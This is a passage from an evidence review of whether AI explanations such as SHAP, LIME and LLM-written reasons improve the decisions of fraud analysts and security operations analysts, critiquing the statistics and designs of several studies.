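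The evidence that adding the score lowered accuracy is also weak. The p-value was 0.08, so chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about 8% of the time. The researchers called it significant because they had set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the more common 0.05.

The mix of payments also affects the ranking. Only about 15% of the payments these analysts normally review are fraudulent, and in the experiment they still approved most payments. At the normal rate, an analyst who catches 31.1% of fraud and declines 12% of good payments would be right on 0.15 × 0.311 + 0.85 × 0.88 = 79.5% of payments. The same calculation gives 77% for payment details alone, 72% for the score and 78% to 80% for the three kinds of explanation. So on a realistic mix, analysts might have been slightly more accurate with explanations than with payment details alone, instead of less accurate. This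 assumes that they would catch the same share of fraud and decline the same share of good payments if fraud were rarer.

The analysts' preferences were a poor guide to their accuracy. Of the three methods, they rated TreeInterpreter most favorably, although they were least accurate when using it. They liked LIME least, perhaps because it was repetitive, with the same feature appearing in 90% of its explanations.

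### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, using payments the analysts hadn't seen. Five of the nine researchers were at Carnegie Mellon University and the other four, including Jesus, were at Feedzai.

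The retailer's model gives each payment a score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves the 82% of payments that score below 500 and declines the 3% that score above 617. Analysts review most of the rest. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real fraud rate of 15%, used 500 payments in each condition, and let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work.

The other addition was two kinds of *placebo explanation*, which look like real explanations but don't account for the score. "Random" explanations listed randomly chosen features. "Irrelevant" ones listed facts such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the card number, and colored them red or green at random. If analysts do better with real explanations than with placebos, the content must be helping, but if they do equally well with both, any benefit probably comes from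 something else, such as pausing to read.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good payments declined | Dollar regret | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 66 s |
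| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With random explanations | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant explanations | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62 s |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding real explanations to the score did not significantly improve any measure of decision quality, and analysts took 6 to 16 seconds longer per payment. The slowdown was statistically significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Analysts were about as accurate with the placebos as with the real explanations.

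The analysts noticed the difference between real explanations and placebos. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of 27% to 36% with real explanations. With placebos, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and they rated the available information as worse than when they had no score at all. Real explanations did not improve their decisions, although a survey of the analysts would have suggested that they helped.

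### What a mistake costs

Accuracy counts every error equally, so an analyst who approved every payment would score 85%, more than any row in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore judged decisions mainly by *dollar regret*, the share of the possible revenue that the store loses through wrong decisions. With their cost estimates, the formula is

regret = (0.8 × good payments declined + 3 × frauds approved) / (4 × all good payments)

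where each quantity is a total in dollars.

The researchers value a good $100 payment at $400 to the store, because they expect the customer to spend another $300 later. They estimate that if an analyst declines it, the store has a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300, for an expected loss of $50 + $30 = $80. They put the cost of approving a $100 fraud at $300, because the store loses the goods, refunds the real cardholder, pays a fee and may attract more fraud. A missed fraud therefore costs almost four times as much as a blocked good payment of the same value.

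The researchers give the cost of a missed fraud as −3, but the sign must be wrong. The formula adds this term, so with −3 every missed fraud would reduce the regret. The results also fit +3. The reported regret for payment details alone is 9.5%. If all payments had the same value, the error rates would give about 10.5% with +3 and about −3% with −3.

Regret shows why the score's large gain in accuracy was worth so little money. Suppose all 500 payments in a condition were worth $100, with 75 frauds and 425 good payments. The possible revenue is 425 × $400 = $170,000. With the score, analysts declined about 28 fewer good payments, which saves about $2,300, or 1.3% of the possible revenue, and they caught hardly any more fraud. In the real data, where payments differed in value, regret fell from 9.5% to 8.9%, but the drop was not significant.

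Adding SHAP to the score would lose the store a little money in this example. Analysts declined about 6 fewer good payments, saving $480, but approved about 8 more frauds, costing almost $2,500. Accuracy barely changed. The increase in approved frauds could be chance, since there were so few frauds in each condition, but analysts caught less fraud with every kind of explanation, real or placebo, than with the score alone.

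The cost estimates are rough. Amarasinghe and colleagues chose them after the experiment, using sales records and conversations with the analysts, and guessed the 50% chance of losing a blocked sale. But they repeated the analysis with many other values, such as a missed fraud costing from one to six times the payment. No combination produced a significant difference in regret between conditions.

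### How far the fraud results can be trusted

The biggest weakness is that only three analysts took part. The retailer had no others, so the researchers couldn't assign different conditions to different groups. Instead, they assigned payments to conditions at random and used a regression to adjust for differences between analysts. The slowdown from SHAP and TreeInterpreter remained. The 2024 version of the paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, states that this confirms its conclusions despite the small number of analysts.

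The adjustment makes it unlikely that one slow analyst produced the result, but it doesn't show how a fourth analyst would behave. The interviews after the experiment suggest that this could vary a lot. One analyst used the explanations as pointers to parts of the data, as long as they usually matched experience. Another gave up on explanations that didn't make sense and worked faster as a result. The third read them carefully and double-checked them.

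The analysts also all saw the conditions in the same order, starting with payment details alone, then the score, then the explanations, with SHAP first and the placebos last. Some of the apparent benefit of the score may therefore come from practice. Practice should have helped even more in the explanation stage, so it can't easily explain the lack of improvement there, but boredom might. The analysts approved 72% of payments in the first stage, 81% in the second and about 86% with the placebos, which looks like a drift toward approving everything.

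The times also include a penalty of 10 minutes for each escalated payment. Analysts escalated 5.9% of payments without the score and 2.2% with it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. Without the penalty, a decision took about 44 seconds with payment details alone and 38 with the score. Analysts don't seem to have skipped the placebo explanations, because without the penalty they spent about 49 to 53 seconds per payment with placebos, compared with 42 to 49 with real explanations. This doesn't fit Amarasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time the placebos appeared.

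The study could also have missed a small benefit. It would have needed about 5,500 payments in each condition, 11 times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 82% to 84%. The results make a gain of more than about 6 percentage points unlikely, but they are compatible with the tiny average gain that Haag found in pooled experiments.

Neither study found that explanations significantly improved decisions compared with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues wrongly say that the 2021 study found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, and they describe their own conclusion as drastically different. The studies do differ on the score, which seemed to lower accuracy in 2021 and raise it in 2022. The different fraud rates explain only part of this, since the 2021 results imply that accuracy would still be lower with the score than with payment details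 at a fraud rate of 15%. The rest may be chance, because the 2021 control conditions were small.

Both studies tested only post-hoc explanations, almost entirely on payments where the model was unsure. An explanation of a middling score tends to list some reasons for suspicion and some against, which doesn't help the analyst much in deciding. A SOC analyst also investigates alerts with very high scores, where the reasons may be more informative. An interpretable model might also help analysts more than post-hoc explanations do.

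In the interviews, the analysts asked for several things that a standard list of SHAP values doesn't provide. They wanted explanations they could easily check against other data on the payment, and they wanted to know how accurate explanations of the same kind had been in the past. One analyst also asked for all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling.

### Blocking malicious domains

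A study with many more people also found no improvement. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity worked with an AI on blocking malicious internet domains. Different people used different versions of the AI. The control was presumably the same AI without explanations, since the researchers report the effect of including them.

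Explanations did not make the task feel more demanding, but they did not improve performance either. People reported lower trust after working with the AI with explanations. The fraud analysts, by contrast, had become more confident in their decisions, though their performance also did not improve.

The participants' comments suggest that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing the AI's cutoffs made some cases more ambiguous. For example, the AI might flag a domain because it is three days old. A person who knows that most new businesses have new domains may find this reason weak, even if the AI is right to combine it with other signs. Without the explanation, that person might have assumed that the AI had a better reason.

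Lower trust can help if people become skeptical mainly when the AI is wrong, because they then reject more of its mistakes. But that should have improved their performance, and it didn't improve, so their skepticism probably wasn't limited mainly to the AI's mistakes. As the title implies, they kept relying on the AI anyway.

This study is better evidence than the fraud studies in one respect, because 139 people are much less likely than three to share the same odd habits. But it can't rule out a small benefit. If it had two groups of equal size, it could measure the effect of explanations only to within about a third of a standard deviation, which is larger than Haag's pooled estimate of 0.09.

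### Warnings about phishing

Explanations had a clearer benefit in *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025), which tested PhishXplain, a browser extension that warns people about phishing sites and points out what is suspicious about them. The extension's developers split 150 people into two groups and showed one group these warnings and the other generic ones. The group that saw explanations understood the signs of phishing better and identified phishing more accurately, even when no warning was on the screen. People who knew little about security gained the most.

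The generic warning works much like an AI-only control, because both groups learn that the software flagged a site as dangerous but only one learns why. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the explanation fairly well, although the two kinds of warning may also have differed in length and design. The developers were also testing their own product.

Explanations probably helped here and not in the fraud studies for two reasons. First, a person can check a phishing clue at once, for example by reading the misspelled web address that the warning points to. Second, the clue is a general lesson about phishing that a beginner can apply to the next site. A SOC analyst already knows these signs and would probably learn less from the warning.

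### Choosing what the analyst sees

The most favorable result in alert triage comes from a tool that reduces the information analysts see. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a single alert can come with dozens of features, and an analyst has to guess which ones matter. Its two datasets have 83 and 47 features per event. The researchers all worked at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency.

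ContextBuddy learns which features to suggest in three steps:

1. The researchers sort the features into groups, such as packet counts and payload information. Simulated analysts, which are programs that learn by trial and error, request one group at a time until they are ready to classify the event. They earn points for correct and confident answers and lose points for repeated requests.
2. A second program watches which groups the simulated analysts request for each kind of event, and learns to imitate them.
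3. When a new alert arrives, the program suggests the groups that look most useful. It also shows SHAP values as evidence for and against each type of attack, but doesn't recommend an answer.

In the experiment, 13 non-experts classified alerts under three conditions. They saw all the features in one condition and only the features that ContextBuddy suggested in another. With the suggested features, their accuracy improved by 21.1% and they needed 24% less time. In the third condition, they could change the suggested selection, and the results were mixed.

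No participant in this experiment saw a verdict from the AI, so there was no AI-only control to compare with an explained prediction. Participants in the suggested condition also had fewer features to read, which may account for the whole benefit. The result is good evidence that selecting information helps beginners, but very little evidence about whether explaining a model's decision helps them.

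In the fraud studies, each explanation added six items to a page that was already full, whereas ContextBuddy shortened the page, much as the fraud analyst who was tired of scrolling had asked. That might explain the difference in results, but experience might explain it just as well, because the fraud analysts, unlike the 13 volunteers, were professionals who knew which details to look at. Singh and colleagues plan to test the tool with SOC analysts.

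They also tested ContextBuddy on the simulated analysts, whose F1 rose by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on the other. An XGBoost model did the classifying in these tests, so the gain shows that the suggested features help a program. In about 15 cases, the suggestions led a simulated analyst to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, usually a false alarm about a harmless event. A person who can see only the suggested features faces an additional risk, because those features may not include the detail that would clear up the alert.

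### Comparing styles of explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways to present an AI's recommendation about an alert. Rajhans is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software and so has an interest in tools like these. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four presented in each way.

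| Style | Accuracy | Time per alert | Effort (0–100) | Changed their first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

The written reasons were two or three sentences that went from an observation to a conclusion. A counterfactual might be that the alert would have a lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. Some counterfactuals had sliders so people could try other values.

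There was no strict AI-only control, because every style gave at least some insight into the AI's output. The confidence display came closest. Adding reasons that people could choose to open raised accuracy by 17 points over that display, far more than any explanation did in the fraud studies.

This number probably overstates the benefit. It comes from 96 decisions per style, and Rajhans recommends caution because the sample is small. Rajhans rotated the order of the styles but doesn't mention rotating the alerts among them, so one style may have had easier alerts. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they were nearly always right, people could reach 82% just by following the AI more often.

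Part of the pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can check them, because a counterfactual about a threat list gives the analyst something specific to look up. But counterfactuals had no benefit on average in Haag's pooled experiments, and they were the slowest and most tiring style here. Written reasons were the fastest, but beginners sometimes accepted them without thinking.

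### Assistants that use language models

Many security teams now use language models to sort threat reports or suggest a response to an incident. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which people made security decisions with and without such a model. Using the model could make people more accurate, but it could also lead them to rely on it too much and think less independently.

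This kind of comparison shows whether an assistant is useful, but not whether its explanations are, because it has no AI-only control group, which would get the same recommendations from the same assistant without the explanations.

A third group given placebo explanations would be even more useful here than it was in the fraud study. Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so people may respond to the confident tone instead of the facts. A placebo could keep the tone but leave out the relevant facts.

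Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, found some signs of such an effect. Malamas is at the Hellenic Open University and Koutras at Focal Point, a company in Belgium. Their participants, not all of them SOC analysts, triaged simulated alerts with an AI that was sometimes misleading. They accepted its recommendations more often when the wording was assertive than when it was hedged, and some mentioned the tone when justifying their decisions. Even participants who had become skeptical of the AI were more willing to follow an assertive recommendation.

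This is weak evidence because Malamas and Koutras describe the pattern without giving effect sizes, and they had no condition without explanations. They also report that people who saw the AI make an early mistake kept overruling it even after it improved. But all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so it isn't clear how some could have seen mistakes earlier than others.

Still, wording could affect how an analyst handles the night-time login. Given the same evidence, an assistant could write that the new country and new device "show that the account is compromised" or that they "may mean the account is compromised". If the employee is on a business trip with a new laptop, the first version is wrong, and it gives the analyst less reason to call the employee and find out.

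## Explanation tools in working security teams

In the experiments in the last section, researchers decided when people saw an explanation, but analysts in a working SOC can choose not to open one. Controlled experiments are hard to run in a SOC, so researchers mostly study logs, interview staff or work alongside them. These methods can show whether analysts use a tool and what they think of it, but usually not whether it makes their decisions more accurate.

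### A panel that analysts rarely opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of explanations at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, with a team of 11 analysts who took turns handling security incidents. A classifier labeled files such as PDFs as malicious, benign or uncertain. The researchers added a panel that showed SHAP values for the ten most influential features of each file, with red bars for features that pointed toward malware and green bars for those that pointed away from it.

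The study compares the new panel with an explanation tool the analysts already had, rather than with no explanations. The researchers logged the team's work for 36 days before they added the panel and 43 days after. The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" for deeper investigation. They opened the old explanation in 2 of the 9 events before the change and the new one in 2 of the 8 after it.

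These numbers are too small to show whether the new panel changed anything. With 2 out of 8, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. The analysis also covers only promoted events, so it doesn't show how often analysts opened explanations for the other 2,817 alerts, which made up nearly all of their triage.

The paper also states that the explanations did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) repeats this. But the published logs show only whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right. They agreed in 15 of the 16 events where the classifier gave a definite answer. An analyst who accepted a wrong answer from the classifier would count as agreeing, so the study can't show whether accuracy changed.

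There is even less evidence on trust. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the same pilot, says that the tools increased trust, although only one analyst had filled in the questionnaire. The 2022 version says only that the tools were meant to increase trust.

The pilot is more useful for explaining why analysts used the panel so little. They did most of their work in an incident-tracking system that showed the classifier's verdict, but to see the panel they had to open a different program and expand a menu. Some analysts said they did not use it because they had missed the one-day training.

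A better location might not have been enough, because checking the classifier wasn't part of the analysts' job. Several detectors had examined each file and often disagreed, and understanding one detector's reasoning was a slow way to resolve the disagreement. Analysts could look at the file itself or use displays that colleagues had already adapted to their needs. Nyre-Yu and colleagues had assumed that understanding the model's reasoning would help with triage, but concluded that this was "a false premise".

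The people who maintained the classifier were more interested. Maintainers look for wrong predictions and decide which files to add to the training data, so a list of influential features is closer to what they need. In interviews, three of them said the panel lacked the model's confidence, which they needed to judge its output. They also suggested adding similar past cases, a link to the part of the file that triggered each feature, and plain definitions of the features. A name like "pdf text keyword view" means little to someone who didn't build the model.

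The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If a maintainer treats an analyst's agreement as independent confirmation, the model's mistakes could end up in its own training data.

### A signature beside SHAP and LIME

Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one Norwegian SOC to find out what analysts think of the explanations they do read. The interviewees saw the signature for network scans described earlier, the alert it produced, and a similar alert from a neural network. They saw the neural network's alert first without an explanation, then with the top three features from LIME or SHAP, a summary of the training data, and text on how to read the scores.

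The participants found the signature's alert detailed and easy to understand, but limited in what it could detect. They thought the neural network's explained alert gave a better overview of the data. One participant said it pointed to features they would never have thought of checking, and that starting with the most important ones sped up their work. As a group, though, the participants didn't think either kind of alert was faster to analyze, and they thought the neural network's alert required more skill.

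The Norwegian participants also said the explanations weren't enough to base a decision on, and they couldn't see how to influence the model's future predictions. Many wanted to know more about how the model worked in general, which surprised the researchers, who had planned to hide such details from analysts. In the Sandia pilot, by contrast, analysts showed little interest in the model. This may be because the Norwegian participants were discussing an unfamiliar system in an interview, while the Sandia analysts had alerts to clear and already trusted their classifier.

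An unfamiliar feature can also rank highly because of a quirk in the training data, as time to live may have in this alert. The other two features SHAP ranked highest were a protocol field and the size of a network buffer. None of the three describes the burst of connection requests that the signature detects.

Before the comparison, Eriksson and Grov asked participants what makes a good alert. The participants wanted several things, none of which SHAP or LIME provides. They wanted an alert they could act on, with a title that named the suspected attack. They wanted to know which computers were internal, what services these ran, and where on the network the sensor was. They also asked for colleagues' earlier analyses of similar alerts and the past accuracy of the signature or model.

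The study reports what ten people at one organization thought of one example. They didn't triage any alerts for the researchers, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have changed their decisions.

### When a relevant explanation is enough

Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025) heard similar requests from a much wider group. For *Survey Perspective*, they received 236 survey responses from security staff. People had used AI to write some of these, so the researchers kept only those they judged to be written by humans, without reporting how many remained. A longer paper reports 248 survey responses, and its description of the method doesn't mention this check. It also includes 24 interviews with analysts on four continents, which are probably the better evidence.

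During triage, the analysts interviewed wanted a short summary, signs of an attack they could recognize, and next steps. Several said they would skip detailed feature scores at first. They also wanted to know how an alert related to others, since a phishing email and a later change in a user's privileges may be part of the same attack. Senior analysts, who hunt for hidden threats and write reports, had more use for the model's internals.

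Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a failed login. A typical explanation today might highlight the log entry for the wrong password. They would instead explain that the same address had been used to try several computers, that the username "admin" doesn't exist on this one, and that the address matches a known password-guessing campaign.

They also report that analysts accepted explained outputs even from less accurate models if the explanations seemed relevant. This finding is based on what analysts said rather than on observations of their decisions. The clearest support is one analyst's remark that extra information with 60% accuracy could still save time almost 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when to rely on it.

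Whether this attitude helps or harms depends on how easily the analyst can check the information. Suppose an alert takes 10 minutes to investigate by hand, and checking the tool's explanation takes 2 minutes. If the explanation is right 60% of the time, and the analyst investigates by hand whenever it fails the check, the average alert takes 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 minutes. The tool cuts the average time by 40%, even though it is often wrong. If checking takes 6 minutes, the average alert takes 10 minutes and the tool saves nothing. An analyst who over-relies on the tool and doesn't check saves the most time but acts on wrong information in 40% of cases.

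Analysts may not learn from experience when to trust the tool, either. If they escalate a harmless login, a colleague will soon discover the mistake, but if they dismiss a real intrusion, they may hear nothing for months, if ever, and until then the dismissal looks like a success. Relevance is also a weak sign of accuracy, because a reference to a real phishing campaign will seem relevant to almost any suspicious email, including a harmless one.

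Rastogi and colleagues summarize their interviews with a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. To make it, they sorted statements by level of detail and scored each for trust from 1 to 5. The curve shows how analysts talked about trust but doesn't measure whether they trusted the right outputs. Analysts reportedly took 3.3 minutes per alert with the researchers' layered design and 4.1 with basic explanations, but the researchers don't say how many people took part or how they were assigned to the two designs.

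### The work of reading explanations

Explanations also take time to read. For *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, Singh and Mulgund (2025) interviewed 12 people, including threat analysts, detection engineers and heads of security ("infobesity" is their word for severe information overload). They found that AI tools shifted attention from the original signal to the tools' explanations of it. Analysts had to read and verify confidence scores, highlighted features and records of where the data came from, which the researchers call *explanation load*.

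For example, a team might spend 200 minutes reviewing 200 raw alerts at a minute each. If an AI tool reduces these to 40 cases, but each explanation takes five minutes to read and verify, the team still spends 200 minutes. It might make better decisions, or it might spend less of that time looking at the logins themselves.

The interviewees alternated between deferring to AI and being skeptical of it. Singh's research has since grown to 32 interviews, according to *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, an AI-written, staff-edited article from the University at Buffalo School of Management. The article reports that trust rose after visible successes and fell after errors. When people and the AI disagreed, organizations used second opinions, double approvals and written reasons for overruling the AI.

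The interviewees also considered whether they could later defend a decision to auditors, regulators or lawyers. This gives them a reason to want an explanation even when it doesn't change their decision. The same concern could lead an analyst to follow a doubtful recommendation over a hunch, because a well-documented explanation makes the recommendation easier to defend.

Interviews are a good way to discover a problem like explanation load, but they can't measure it. The fraud experiments provide some evidence for this load, since analysts took longer per payment when the score came with explanations. The Sandia analysts largely avoided it by not opening the panel.

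### How well analysts explain their own decisions

Human analysts' explanations are a useful baseline for deciding how good a machine's explanations need to be. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases based on real alarms from their own workplace and write down why each was a true or false alarm. They had their usual tools but no AI.

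| Alarm | Actual cause | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Valid explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port scanning | The company's own scheduled security scan | 12 | 8 |
| Unusual outgoing connections | Permitted traffic from developers | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | Real threat, connection blocked | 9 | 5 |
| Heavy traffic to a Microsoft address | Windows checking its internet connection | 9 | 2 |
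| Suspicious internal traffic | Unstable Wi-Fi | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | Real threat, file quarantined | 10 | 4 |

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). According to the paper's totals, they gave both a correct verdict and a valid explanation in 22 decisions (31%). They gave 57 explanations for correct verdicts, and the abstract's figure of 39% is the share of those that were valid. The case-by-case results add up to 23 valid explanations instead of 22, but this hardly matters.

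The paper scores the Microsoft case as a false alarm but describes it in a footnote as a true one, because that computer should never have produced such traffic. Without this case, 85% of the verdicts were correct and 35% were both correct and validly explained, so the overall pattern remains. The 83% is also less impressive than it sounds, because four of the six cases counted as false alarms and an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%.

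The standard for a valid explanation was fairly strict. For example, saying "everything is normal" didn't count as a reason for calling something a false alarm, nor did repeating the detector's verdict. Three researchers judged the answers and initially agreed on 82% of them. Moosmann and colleagues think analysts often relied on intuition, but acknowledge that some may have known the reason and expressed it badly. That seems likely for at least some analysts, since they had about five minutes per case.

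Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who explained well. One participant with over ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons. The best performers compared several fields in the logs and looked up computers in the company's asset database. Many participants complained that information was missing, but nearly everything they asked for was already in the logs or that database.

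The results suggest that explanations could improve analysts' reports more than their verdicts. Perfect explanations could have corrected at most 12 verdicts, but they could have supplied a valid reason for 38 correct ones. These reasons would be useful when an analyst hands a case to a colleague or a customer asks why the SOC ignored an alarm. However, the study involved no AI, so it doesn't show that a tool would produce these reasons or that analysts would use them.

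Moosmann and colleagues also checked for the actual cause of the alarm, which SHAP isn't meant to identify. In the developer case, a perfectly faithful attribution might have highlighted the destination addresses and the number of connections, but the analyst would still have needed to know that a firewall rule allowed this traffic.

### What analysts ask for and what attribution supplies

The night-time login from the start illustrates the gap between the two:

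| What the analyst wants to know | What feature attribution supplies | What could answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Is this normal for the employee? | New country: +0.45 | Past logins and travel bookings |
| Does the laptop belong to the company? | New device: +0.25 | The list of laptops it has issued |
| Is this part of a known attack? | Nothing, unless the model has a column for it | Reports of attacks from the same address |
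| What happened after the login? | Nothing, if the model scores only the login | Records of the files the account opened |

An interpretable model has the same limitation. A rule about new countries and new devices is easy to follow, but it doesn't show whether the employee is traveling. Adding a column for travel bookings might make the model more accurate and more informative. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, lists related obstacles, such as explanations that are poorly integrated with other tools or whose format doesn't match the concepts analysts use.

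A tool that collected this kind of evidence was popular at a university SOC. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in which two of the researchers worked as analysts and built an AI assistant. The assistant used a language model to query the SOC's systems, look up suspicious addresses and draft a report. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real tickets over about three months.

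Analysts hardly used the assistant in its first four weeks. They normally attached screenshots of their sources to a report, but the assistant gave its findings only as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then made the assistant attach a screenshot of each source it had consulted. Use increased, and in the last four weeks the SOC ran 48% of its tickets through the assistant. Because a separate program took the screenshots, analysts could see at a glance that a result was in the threat database and that the language model had not invented it.

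The screenshots probably helped, but the study had no control group, and only three tickets came before the screenshots. Analysts were also getting used to the assistant and writing their own instructions for it. The researchers put the time savings at 30% to 50%, based on estimates from the three most frequent users, but nobody had timed the same analysts without the assistant. Hahn and colleagues observed a similar change from skepticism to regular use at a company where researchers spent six months developing AI tools with the security staff. Both groups of researchers studied tools they had helped build, and regular use doesn't show that decisions improved.

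Banstola and colleagues also found that analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. This suggests they weren't simply accepting whatever it wrote, though the researchers didn't independently check whose verdicts were right. One analyst caught an invented web address only by asking where it had come from, since it looked just like the real findings.

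Most of the disagreements involved alerts that the assistant had labeled uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of those 40 alerts as harmless, and 15 of these came from the same signature, which detects a tunneling service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use such tunnels, but students also use them for their own projects, and the analysts knew how common that was on their campus. None of the assistant's sources contained this information.

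## Whether people learn from explanations

The analysts at the university SOC knew something about tunnels on their campus that none of their assistant's sources contained. Conversely, a detector can rely on signs its operators have never noticed. For example, a model trained on millions of logins might find that intruders often change an account's mail-forwarding settings within minutes of getting in. If an explanation names this sign and an analyst sees it in a few alerts, the analyst may later spot it without the model.

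For this to work, the sign must be real and not a quirk of the training data, and the explanation must name it in terms the analyst understands. The analyst must then read the explanation, remember it, and notice when it applies to a new case. Trattner (2026) points out in *Verification Learning Theory* that people seldom notice without prompting that a rule they know applies to a new case.

An operator can also learn when the model tends to be wrong, for instance that it scores frequent travelers too high. This helps the operator decide when to overrule the model, but it is useless once the model is no longer in use. It is also different from learning to recognize attacks, which is what people mean when they claim that explanations teach.

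The idea that people can learn from a machine's explanations is older than SHAP and LIME. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* attributes the term *ultra-strong machine learning* to Michie. The term means that people measurably improve at a task after they receive the theory a machine has learned. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) adds that people who study the theory should do better than people who learn from randomly selected examples. The theory in this research is a set of logical rules, so people learn directly from an interpretable model.

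### What a test needs

Besides taking the AI away and including an AI-only control, experimenters should have a group that never has AI, since people improve with practice. Suppose three groups start with the same skill and get these results:

| Help during practice | Correct before | Correct afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 68% |
| Model's score | 60% | 64% |
| Score and explanation | 60% | 68% |

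The explanation improved learning by 4 points compared with the score alone, but people who practiced without any AI learned just as much. Both control groups are needed to see that the explanation only made up for the harm done by the score.

### Studies in which people learned

*Benefits of Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), from Eindhoven University of Technology, compared people who saw an AI's explanations with people who saw only its advice and people who had no AI. Over 80 trials, 458 participants predicted the next symbol in a fixed sequence with some noise. The AI support stopped after 40 trials. People who saw explanations learned faster than both other groups. They also recovered better when the support stopped.

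This is good evidence that people can learn from explanations. However, the benefit was much smaller on harder tasks, and a fixed sequence is unusually easy to learn this way. Once people know the pattern, they hardly need the AI. Analysts have to recognize many patterns at once, and most of these aren't fixed.

Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024) also used an AI-only control in *Tell me more, tell me more*. They asked 573 people to match Google Street View pictures to Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each answer, everyone saw the AI's choice of city, and about half also saw a LIME explanation that highlighted the parts of the picture behind that choice, such as Hamburg's red brick buildings. Because people answered first, their scores measure what they could do alone.

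Participants matched 5.3 of 10 pictures correctly on average. The reported correlation implies that those given explanations matched only about a quarter of a picture more than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The score includes the first picture, which participants judged before getting any feedback, so it slightly understates any learning.

Förster and colleagues report that explanations improved the "learning outcome" of people who had never visited Germany or Israel, which was measured by people's own ratings of how much they had learned. These ratings were almost unrelated to people's scores, with a correlation of 0.06. The fraud analysts' confidence was a similarly poor indicator of their performance.

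The content of an explanation can affect how much people learn. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 628 people tried to choose the best of seven exercises for each of several fictional characters. They chose for five characters alone, then for 14 with help from an AI that was right 71% of the time, then for five more alone. An ordinary explanation listed the reasons for the AI's choice. A *contrastive* explanation compared that choice with the one a layperson would probably make, for example by explaining why running suits a character's goals better than pilates.

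In the final test, after adjusting for first-test scores, people who had seen contrastive explanations were right 47% of the time, compared with 39% for ordinary explanations and 32% for no AI. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was significant, but the one between ordinary explanations and no AI was not. The experiment shows that contrastive explanations taught people more than ordinary ones, but not how much either added to the AI's recommendation, because no group saw the recommendation without an explanation. An analyst is likely to mistake the night-time login for that of an employee on holiday, so a contrastive explanation might describe how the two differ.

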